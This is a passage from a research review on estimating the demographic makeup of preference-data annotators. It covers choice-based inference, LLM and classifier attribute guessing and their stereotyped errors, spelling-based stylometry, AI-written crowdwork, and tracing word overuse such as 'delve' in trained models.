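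Many candidate items will fail. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that PRISM participants preferred answers with a less human-like tone. It tested whether some groups, such as women, favoured a warmer style, and found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Movva and colleagues found some preferences in Community Alignment that varied with country, gender or politics, so suitable items may exist there, but nobody has shown that those differences hold in another dataset.

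### Unstable answers

People do not always make the same judgement twice, and a change in how consistently they choose can look like a change in who they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same participant. In 136 of 683 such pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

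Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

Random choices move the rate at which each group prefers an answer towards 50%. Suppose group A prefers an answer 70% of the time and group B 50%, and a fifth of the choices in the undocumented dataset are effectively random. Group A's rate falls to 66%, while B's stays at 50%. If every annotator belonged to A, the auditor would observe 66% and estimate that only 80% of them did. The error disappears if the reference dataset has the same amount of random choice, but the auditor usually cannot measure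 this without repeated items.

Inconsistency can also bias ratings in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so an auditor could easily mistake a dataset with many careless annotators for one from a more permissive demographic group. Demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so knowing who the annotators were would not have revealed how carefully they worked.

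### Effects of the platform

Where people judge answers, and what they use the models for, can affect their choices far more than the demographic differences measured so far. Movva and colleagues compared several preference datasets. They had an AI judge mark which of two answers showed a given feature more strongly, then estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, but less likely to win in Anthropic HH. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

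Refusals show the same contrast. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic HH, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Some of the contrast may come from who the annotators were, since people who visit a chatbot website for fun are probably not much like paid contractors. Some may also come from their situations, since visitors can ask for whatever they want and are annoyed when a model refuses, whereas contractors follow a client's instructions. The totals cannot separate these two explanations.

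Datasets also differ in the answers annotators had to choose between. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared general chatbot-arena data with PRISM and another preference dataset, MultiPref. Structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in the arena data, 47% in MultiPref and 20% in PRISM. How often annotators chose a formatted answer therefore depends partly on which answers the models produced. Annotators in PRISM and MultiPref also tended to prefer more polite answers, but those in the arena data did not.

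Even a strong preference with an obvious political interpretation can have another cause. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than answers that did not. Movva and colleagues report that 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning, so an auditor who inferred from this preference that most were conservative would be wrong. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked.

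## Inferring traits from text the annotators wrote

Some annotators write prompts, explanations or whole conversations as well as choosing answers. A demographic text classifier predicts an author's traits from such text. Language models can often identify an author's country from a long personal chat history, but on the short conversations in preference datasets, models have done little better than always predicting the most common group. Their errors also follow stereotypes, which biases estimates of the annotators' composition in a predictable direction.

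### When the text is usable

The auditor needs text that the annotators wrote and a way to tell which texts came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment provide both. Other collections link texts to people less reliably. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and could group conversations by user only through hashed IP addresses and location, so two people sharing a connection might look like one. Late in the collection period, large numbers of prompts also used identical templates for tasks such as translation, which suggests that software was sending them.

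Text that meets both conditions may still contain few clues about who wrote it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, reproduces the record of one PRISM participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64 with a vocational education who had never married. When asked to describe his preferences, he wrote that people achieve more when they work together, which almost anyone could have said.

The topics annotators discuss can be more informative. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compared what different groups discussed in PRISM. Younger participants talked more about job searches, older ones about elections, women about recipes and travel, and people in the Americas about abortion. These are differences between averages, so one conversation about recipes is only weak evidence that its author is a woman.

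Annotators also don't always choose their topics. In 4,898 of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, participants were instructed to discuss something controversial or related to their values. In Community Alignment, about 75% of the English conversations opened with a prompt that Zhang and colleagues had supplied. One of these prompts is a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry, an Indian city, but it isn't evidence that the annotator lived in India. Zhang and colleagues also told annotators to leave personal information out of the prompts they wrote themselves.

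### Training a classifier or prompting a language model

To train a classifier, the auditor starts with a dataset whose writers reported their own traits. They join each person's text into one document and convert it into numbers, such as word frequencies, average sentence length and the share of text on each topic. The classifier learns which combinations of these numbers go with which group. The auditor then tests it on people none of whose text was used in training, so that it cannot score well by recognising individuals.

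A prompted language model needs no training data, although the auditor still needs self-reports to test it. The auditor gives the model one person's text and a list of categories, and asks it to choose. The text should exclude the chatbot's replies. Combining a person's messages gives the model more evidence, and stops someone who wrote 50 messages from counting as 50 people.

Broad categories can make a model look accurate. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a survey sample of Twitter users with a median age of about 33. One of the four age categories ran from 25 to 64, so a model that always chose it would probably have been right most of the time. The models could also see names and profile pictures, which an auditor of a preference dataset rarely has.

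The prompt should let the model answer "undetermined" when the text gives no basis for a choice, as the prompt in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) does. This makes it a better template for an audit than the influential 2024 prompt that Robin Staab and colleagues wrote for Reddit comments, which does not let the model decline to guess. In the version adapted in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the model plays an expert investigator and gives its top three guesses. A model can also grade the evidence. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a five-point scale that ran from traits the writer had stated to traits with no clue.

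Models often guess who wrote a text even when they cannot tell. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel et al., 2025) tested 18 models on 212 everyday questions with no explicit clue to the author, such as what to know before going on a cruise. Among three models compared, GPT-4.1 Mini attributed 157 questions to men and 53 to women, Llama-3.3-70B attributed 105 and 64, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 57 and 82. An auditor who trusted these labels would have estimated that men wrote 75%, 62% or 41% of the questions, depending on the model. When the models guessed a race, they nearly always chose White over Black, the only other option. Instructing the models to abstain when they lacked evidence sharply reduced the guessing, and GPT-5 almost always abstained without that instruction.

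A model's abstentions can bias the estimate even when all its labels are correct. Suppose half of 100 annotators are women, and a model correctly labels 40 of the men and 20 of the women but abstains on everyone else. Women are then only a third of the people it labelled. The auditor should therefore measure how often the model abstains for each group in a documented dataset.

Traits that annotators state outright need separate treatment, because a phrase like "as a single mother of two" is better evidence than any classifier could provide. The auditor can count such statements first, then remove those messages and run the classifier on the rest. If the messages stay in, the test partly measures how well the classifier extracts stated facts, and its score won't apply to annotators who stated none. Disclosures alone will rarely cover enough people. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman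 and Garimella collected, about one message in 200 mainly disclosed the user's age, and fewer than one in 1,000 mainly disclosed their gender.

### The donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella's May 2026 study is a useful test because its 1,057 participants were crowdworkers, as many annotators are. The researchers used Clickworker to recruit 456 people in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Participants donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which averaged roughly a thousand messages per person before filtering. They reported their age and country, and their gender came from the platform's records.

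The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct flag messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They removed the flagged messages and excluded users with ten or fewer messages. The same model then read the rest of each user's history, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed each trait. The prompts did not include an option to abstain.

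This filtering may have left some disclosures in the text. Zaman and Garimella used the same model to filter and to guess, so that the guesser would have no ability the filter lacked. But any disclosure the model missed while filtering was still there when it guessed. The paper's introduction also describes software that removed place names, while its methods section describes using that software only to measure disclosure. If the names stayed in, some of the success at guessing countries may come from users who mentioned their own city.

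The study measures performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group, and recall is the share of a group's members whom the model assigns to it. For precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to each group's size. The trained classifier in the table used word frequencies, writing style, topics and sentiment.

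| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Trained classifier | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The language model did much better than the trained classifier on country, but only slightly better on age. Its advantage on gender is smaller than the table suggests, because weighted F1 heavily penalises never predicting one of the groups. The model was right about gender 76% of the time, while calling everyone a man would have been right 66% of the time.

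The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Group | People | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.50 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 |

Women made up 34% of the participants, but the model labelled only about 22% as women.

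### The stereotypes behind the errors

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring associations:

- **Technical topics with men.** The model took questions about coding, Linux or finance as signs of a male user. It labelled 165 women as men, but only 56 men as women.
- **Technical skill with the West.** It cited advanced technical knowledge as a reason to place Nigerian and Pakistani professionals in the US or UK.
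- **Fluent English with the US.** It tended to assume that users were American if they wrote good English without local slang or currency. Brazilians often avoided this error because they wrote in Portuguese.
- **Contemporary interests with youth.** It placed people over 45 in younger brackets when they discussed things like 3D modelling software.

A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the explanations alone would be weak evidence. But the pattern of errors is consistent with the explanations, and Panda and colleagues found the same link between technical language and men in the explanations of many other models. A more direct test would be to change the topic of a person's messages, keep everything else the same and check whether the model's guess changes.

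Models can also mistake a formal style for an older author. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested six models on three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question in a college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models matched the answers to the writers and stated their confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models estimated the boy's age without seeing any options. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

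| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Boy's answer attributed to an adult | Boy's age correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

In Lee's data, keeping only the confident guesses would have improved the estimate only for Claude Fable 5, and only slightly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, average confidence was higher on wrong guesses than on right ones. For the other two models, confidence was unrelated to whether the guess was right.

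Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final reduced its accuracy from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that people adapt their style to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%. An auditor who tried several prompts could choose the one that gave the composition they expected, so they should settle on the wording using data with documented annotators before applying it to the undocumented dataset.

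Lee selected texts that contradict the stereotype, so these figures show that the error can be severe but not how common it is. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody can recheck the recorded ages. The better models' success at matching is of little use to an auditor, who rarely has a short list containing the true author. Without such a list, even Claude Fable 5 usually got the boy's age wrong.

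### From long histories to short conversations

The test closest to a real audit used PRISM. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a large language model, one conversation at a time and asked it to choose a category for each of seven traits. It answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused the rest, mostly on controversial topics. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when every conversation gets one label per trait.

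| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple strategy only on gender and English proficiency. On education, it did no better than choosing at random among the three levels. It never predicted that anyone was 55 or over, which is close to what Llama did with the donated histories.

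The amount of text is one likely reason for the difference. PRISM has about five conversations per participant, with short prompts, whereas the donated histories often covered months of work and private life. Zaman and Garimella tested their model on just the first 5% of each history, a few dozen messages on average. Its accuracy was 73% on gender, seven points better than calling everyone a man, and 43% on age, only three points better than always choosing the most common bracket. These messages came from chats that people had started for their own purposes, so the same amount of text from a paid annotation task might reveal less.

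Kimi might have done better with all of a participant's conversations together, or with its reasoning mode switched on. Its input also included the chatbots' replies, which may have made its guesses worse. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore looked for information that might be present inside a model but missing from its answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of two smaller models processing the conversations. When the probes distinguished between two equally large groups, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over, their best scores were around 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. With all the groups included, the best scores were around 0.4. The conversations contain some demographic information, but probably too little to identify most individuals.

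Before large language models existed, researchers had inferred age and gender from blogs and social media. Staab and colleagues later found that language models could profile Reddit users nearly as well as people could. But Reddit users choose their communities and often write about their own lives, while an annotator may be following instructions to test a chatbot on a topic somebody else picked.

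Social media posts can be uninformative too when the model sees little else. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed authors' race from the text of their posts with 79% accuracy. White people made up 79% of the authors, so always guessing White would have been just as accurate. Claude recognised 96% of the White authors but was close to chance for every other group.

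### Why these errors bias an audit

Averaging over many annotators does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the error rates from the donated histories applied to another dataset, the model would label about 50% of an all-female workforce as women, 29% of an evenly split one and 8% of an all-male one.

The errors also tend to confirm what people already suspect. Someone might suspect that a dataset's annotators were mostly young, male and Western, and ask a language model to check. A model with the associations above would tend to give that answer whoever the annotators were. Agreement between several models would not prove the answer right, since they may share stereotypes.

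An auditor can correct a group's estimated share if they know the classifier's error rates for these annotators. But error rates that depend on topic may not transfer between datasets. If technical questions make a model guess "man", it will probably miss more women in a dataset of coding prompts than in one about travel, even if the same women wrote both. The donated-history results for people over 45 could hardly be corrected at all, because the model gave essentially the same answers whether or not such people were present.

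### Whether region is still recoverable

The method might still work for region, despite these problems with age and gender. Country was by far the strongest result in the donated histories, and people reveal where they live through their language, currency, institutions and food. To test this, the table compares the true country shares with the shares an auditor would have got by counting the model's labels. The label counts follow from the study's precision and recall figures and its list of wrong countries.

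| Country | True share | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| India | 43% | 47% |
| Brazil | 19% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 19% | 15% |
| Pakistan | 18% | 10% |
| US or UK | 0% | 11% |
| Other or unclear | 0% | 2% |

The estimate correctly ranks India first and shows large groups from Brazil and Nigeria. But the Pakistani share is little more than half its true size, and about a ninth of the participants appear to be American or British when none were. The second error is serious for an auditor checking whether a company used American annotators or sent the work abroad, because it can make an outsourced workforce look partly American.

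The labels for specific countries were more trustworthy. When the model named Brazil, Nigeria or Pakistan, it was right at least 98% of the time. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the study included nobody from Portugal, Ghana or Bangladesh, whom the model could have mistaken for Brazilians, Nigerians or Pakistanis. Still, if a model labels many annotators as Nigerian and can cite local references in their text, the auditor has fairly good evidence that Nigerians or people from nearby took part. If it labels only a few that way, the auditor has much weaker evidence that few of them took part.

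The evidence is thinner for short conversations in English. With the first quarter of each history, the model correctly placed 94% of Brazilians but 66% of Nigerians and 41% of Pakistanis. Language probably explains much of the gap, and it would not help in a dataset where everyone writes in English. More text did not always improve accuracy, which fell to 81% for Brazilians on the full histories. The study does not explain this drop.

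Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes to distinguish Europeans from people in the Americas, but like the other two-group probes, these scored no higher than about 0.7. They did not ask Kimi to guess region. Kimi's relative success with English proficiency suggests that even short texts retain traces of an author's first language, but first language is an imperfect guide to region, since many non-native speakers live in the US and many Nigerians and Indians grow up speaking English. Researchers can also look for regional spelling and vocabulary across a whole dataset, without guessing where each person is from.

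## Inferring region from the writing style of a dataset

Spelling and phrasing can indicate where people learned English. Stylometry measures features of writing style, such as spelling, word choice and word sequences, to infer something about the source of a text. An auditor can apply it to a whole dataset without guessing where each annotator is from. The method can work well on text that people wrote, but language models generated most of the text in preference datasets, and some annotators use them to write the rest.

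### From features to an estimate

The auditor starts by separating the annotators' own text from everything else, and groups it by annotator if the dataset has IDs. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose features that vary by region or first language but little by topic. "Color" and "colour" qualify, because people everywhere write about colours. "Mumbai" does not, because anyone might ask about the city.
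2. Build reference corpora, which are collections of text by people from known regions. They should resemble the annotators' text in genre and date.
3. Measure how often each feature appears in each reference corpus and in the annotators' text.
4. Average the results for each annotator, then across annotators, and solve for the mix of regions that would produce that average.

The last step uses the same formula as estimates from choices, s = (t − b) / (a − b). Suppose Americans use the American form of a word 95% of the time (a) and Indians 40% (b). If 62% of the forms in the annotators' text are American (t), the estimated American share (s) is 22/55, or 40%. This 55-point gap is far wider than most differences between groups in which answers they prefer. If both reference rates were two points too low, the estimate would be off by about four points, compared with 40 points if the gap were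 five points.

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiles 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling and 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". Which of these forms a text contains still depends somewhat on its topic. "Torch" is listed as the British word for a flashlight, but it is also a software library that appears in a lot of AI code. British programmers write "program" when they mean software, and web page code requires them to write "color". Nayeem and Rafiei dropped the pair "mail" and "post" from one dataset of summarised Reddit posts because "post" usually did not mean mail there.

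British forms are also weak evidence that someone is British, because schools in India, Nigeria and Australia teach largely British conventions. Schools in the Philippines teach American ones. Of the annotators who reported their nationality to Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino and 17% were American, so a spelling count would probably have grouped them together.

More distinctive features are too rare to give a reliable share. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, searched the prompts in two preference datasets for dialect features, such as those of African American English and Singlish. Their software flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in one dataset and 0.64% in the other, and the true rates may be lower because it tends to raise false alarms on text from users. Speakers of these dialects may still be more common than these rates imply, since many people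 switch to standard English when they write to a chatbot.

### Scoring word sequences

Lists of word pairs miss differences in phrasing, such as the American "on the weekend" and the British "at the weekend". Nayeem and Rafiei designed a score called DiAlign to include them. It breaks a text into every sequence of two to five words, which gives 4N − 10 sequences for a text of N words. It discards any that contain the name of a person, place or organisation, or that consist only of very common words. It then looks up how often each remaining sequence appears in American books (A) and British books (B), using Google's digitised books from 1950 to 2022. Sequences missing from either collection are left out, and each of the others gets the weight

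|log₂(A / B)| × |A − B| / (A + B)

The weight is 1.5 times larger if the sequence contains a word from the list of pairs. The American score is the total weight of the sequences that are more common in American books, divided by the total weight of all the sequences.

Suppose a text has only two usable sequences. "Color of the" is eight times as common in American books, so its weight is 3 × 7/9 × 1.5 = 3.5. "At the weekend" is four times as common in British books, so its weight is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. The American score is 3.5/4.7, or 74%. This is the American share of the stylistic evidence, not the probability that the author is American.

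Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It correctly classified 93.18% of them as American or British. The American passages averaged 34 words and the British ones 25, so the score can work on fairly short text. PRISM prompts are even shorter, averaging 13 words, and a prompt of that length yields at most 42 sequences before filtering.

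The test labelled each passage by its outlet rather than its author. An American journalist at the BBC would follow house style and write "colour", and the test would count "British" as the right answer. The result therefore shows that DiAlign can distinguish the conventions of edited news, but not that it can tell where informal writers come from. If American is the positive class, the published precision and recall imply that DiAlign labelled about 10% of the British passages American and 4% of the American passages British. An entirely British collection would then appear to be about 10% American.

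Extending the score to other countries would require new reference corpora. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest building one for Indian English from news organisations and institutional websites, but such writing is very different from a crowdworker's message to a chatbot.

### Identifying a writer's first language

Native-language identification means predicting someone's first language from their writing in another language. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) lists spelling errors, word choice and sentence structure among the useful clues. The standard test uses 1,100 English essays by speakers of 11 languages, taken from a collection whose essays average 348 words. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 identified 91.7% correctly, compared with 71.1% for a simple classifier based on word counts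 and 9% for random guessing. Ng and Markov warn that commercial models may have been trained on these essays.

Some common mistakes matter little to an auditor who wants to know the annotators' region. GPT-4 tended to confuse Hindi with Telugu, for example, but both languages point to India. Correctly identifying Spanish can be less informative, because it is the first language of people in some 20 countries. All the essays were by non-native speakers, so the test doesn't measure how a model would classify the writing of American annotators.

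The method still works on essays of about 200 words. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, used 450 essays by speakers of nine languages, with an average of 193 words and a minimum of 100. Even with names, places and non-English words hidden, GPT-4o identified the writer's first language in 88.9% of cases. A single prompt is probably far too short, but an auditor might be able to collect nearly as much text per person as these essays contain from PRISM, where each participant's feedback totals roughly 155 words.

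Success on essays may not carry over to other writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on learners' essays did poorly on scientific papers. Utami and Sasano trained two models on scientific abstracts from eight language groups, including American and British English. The better model's accuracy fell from 72.8% on abstracts published up to 2015 to 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT, and Utami and Sasano attribute this earlier decline to better machine translation. Their other model increasingly mistook British authors for Americans. The labels came from authors' names and affiliations, so some are probably wrong, but the trend suggests that an auditor needs reference text from the same years as the dataset.

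### American forms in 21 training datasets

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 public datasets for post-training language models. They counted occurrences of the 1,813 pairs instead of using DiAlign because many samples were short. The amount of computation may also have been a factor, since DiAlign has to look up every sequence and they had scored only 10,000 documents from each of the larger text collections.

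Of the 28.9 million words that matched one of the pairs, 76.17% were the American form. In the preference, reward and safety datasets, 80.94% of the 4.67 million matching words were American. The table shows results for some of the individual datasets.

| Dataset | Who wrote most of the text | Matching words | American forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees of Databricks, a US company | 19,997 | 65.3% |
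| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | 1,013,154 | 72.4% |
| No Robots | Hired annotators | 20,951 | 76.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Annotators and models | 488,280 | 78.9% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 61,030 | 83.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 390,601 | 82.7% |
| Nectar | Models | 2,044,872 | 85.1% |

These percentages depend on how the words are weighted. In Anthropic HH, American forms make up 78.9% of all matching words, but their average share across spelling pairs is 93.9%, because that average weights rare and common pairs equally. Matches can also be sparse. Dolly has about 1.3 per record, including the full answer, so a 13-word prompt will often have none.

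### Why 81% American forms does not mean 81% American annotators

More than half of the 4.67 million words come from Nectar and UltraFeedback, which used AI judges instead of human ones. Removing Nectar alone lowers the American share from 80.9% to 77.7%.

Models also wrote the answers in most of the other preference datasets, and they tend to write American English. One likely reason is their training text. Nayeem and Rafiei examined six large text collections and found that the share of American spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of novels. Nayeem and Rafiei also asked ten models questions in English without specifying a variety, and DiAlign classified 66–79% of each model's answers as American.

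Two of the datasets have enough demographic information for a rough check. The documented annotators of Anthropic HH all lived in the US, but only 78.9% of the forms are American. In the summary data from Stiennon and colleagues, 60% of the documented annotators were from the US, and 73.2% of the forms are American. The mismatch is even clearer in Dolly, which has the lowest American share of all 21 datasets although employees of an American company produced it. Some of them may have worked abroad, and the dataset also includes passages from Wikipedia.

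Annotators from different countries can produce the same count of matching words. In an invented example, two projects each produce 10,000 matching words, with 1,000 in the annotators' prompts and 9,000 in the models' answers.

| | Annotators in the US | Annotators in India |
|---|---|---|
| American forms in 1,000 words from prompts | 950 | 400 |
| American forms in 9,000 words from answers | 7,650 | 8,200 |
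| American share of all 10,000 | 86% | 86% |

The two projects' annotators write very differently, but the second project's models use American forms slightly more often, 91% of the time compared with 85% for the first project's. If both projects had used the same models, the totals would have been 86% and 80.5%, so replacing every American annotator with an Indian one would have changed the total by less than six points.

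Looking only at the prompts would remove this problem, but spell-checkers can still hide where people are from. An Indian annotator whose browser is set to American English will see "colour" underlined and may change it. A few prolific Americans could also supply most of the matching words, so the procedure averages within each annotator first.

### Annotators who write with AI

Estimates of how often crowdworkers use AI to write vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or who admitted using AI. They flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only four of 50 (8%) on Prolific. Because the Prolific sample was small, the true rate there could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. They flagged nobody in another group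 of 50 on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI.

Sehgal and colleagues' figure of about 1% of Prolific submissions is much lower than other estimates, possibly because many submissions require little writing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text reported seeing AI-written answers. This is a share of researchers, not workers, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

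How AI editing affects clues to a writer's first language depends on how much the AI changes. Uluslu and colleagues edited their 450 essays in several ways, then used GPT-4o to identify each writer's first language again.

| Version of the essays | First language identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal automatic corrections | 84.2% |
| Grammar corrected by GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% |

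The errors were systematic. When its prediction for a paraphrased essay was uncertain, GPT-4o often answered Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus most often answered Chinese. An auditor could therefore conclude that the same workforce was largely Latin American or largely Chinese, depending on the model used. Running both models would at least reveal the disagreement.

AI can also affect the writing of people who type their own answers. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On average, the suggestions supplied 53% of the text in Indian participants' essays and 42% in Americans'. The suggestions often included pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Participants did not have to ask for suggestions, so the study does not show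 how often annotators would seek them out.

AI use can make an outsourced workforce look partly American. Suppose all the annotators are Indian and use American forms 40% of the time in their own writing, but a third of them submit chatbot text, which uses American forms 85% of the time. The average across annotators rises to 55%, and the mixture formula gives an American share of 27%. Pooling all the words makes the error worse, because AI-written answers are usually longer. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median length was 31 words for flagged participants and 12 for the others. With those lengths, the chatbot would write 56% of the words, and the estimated American share would be 46%.

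### Text that can still support an estimate

The best material is text that annotators wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For later datasets, a developer's records of keystrokes and pasting help. Reading the text is a weaker check. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters accepted 11 of the 46 participants whom copying records and self-reports had flagged.

Human-written demonstrations, which are example answers for an AI to imitate, are especially useful because they contain much more text than prompts. Dolly, No Robots and OpenAssistant all include them. The auditor should first remove quoted passages, code, and ambiguous words such as "post" and "torch". Even then, the results describe the people who wrote the demonstrations, and a developer may have hired different people to compare answers.

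British conventions are stronger evidence of annotators' backgrounds than American conventions are, because chatbots and many spell-checkers push writing towards American English. Suppose 60% of the forms in a dataset's prompts are British, spread across many annotators, while the models' answers are 85% American. The annotators did not get those British forms from the models, so many of them probably learned English under British conventions. They could be in Britain, India, Nigeria or several other countries. If the prompts were 85% American instead, the annotators could be Americans, Filipinos or Indians writing with a chatbot.

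## Working back from a trained model to its annotators

Developers often release a model without its preference data, so outsiders have to study the model instead of the prompts and the annotators' choices. The annotators' feedback changed how the model behaves, and that change may contain traces of who they were. An auditor can look for these traces by comparing the model before and after training on human feedback and asking which population it came to resemble more.

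The "before" version is usually a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers label the "after" version "chat" or "instruct". Meta has released both versions of its Llama models, so much of the research uses them. Comparing the two excludes habits the base model already had, but the remaining difference reflects everything the developer did in between, which can include fine-tuning on example answers and safety training as well as human feedback.

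### The claim about "delve"

In 2024, people noticed that scientists were suddenly using the word "delve" much more often, and many blamed ChatGPT. That April, Alex Hern linked the word to annotators in Africa in a Guardian article. On this theory, "delve" is common in Nigerian English, AI companies hired Africans to judge answers, and those annotators preferred answers that sounded like their own English.

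As with any inference from choices, the word can identify the annotators only if people elsewhere liked it less.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, confirmed the rise in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, where "delves" went from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write roughly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. They found 20 other words with the same pattern, including "showcasing" and "intricate".

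They also searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections of text from different countries, and found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the collections have about a million words, and "delve" appears about once per million words in PubMed. Even if Nigerians used it three times as often, their collection might contain only three examples.

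Word frequencies can also change quickly between models from the same company. In a similar test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 occurrences per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. OpenAI might have replaced its annotators or deliberately discouraged "delve". Juzek and Ward's possible explanations include intervention by the company and differences in their own method.

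Asking annotators about "delve" now may be too late to learn what they originally preferred. Juzek and Ward had 201 people in India choose between pairs of abstracts, one with the overused words and one without. When "delve" was in the opening sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, but they showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots, which annotators working before ChatGPT's release could not have done.

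### What 400 recruits preferred

In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) started from the model instead of a list of notorious words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, had each model write the rest, and compared the results. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words.

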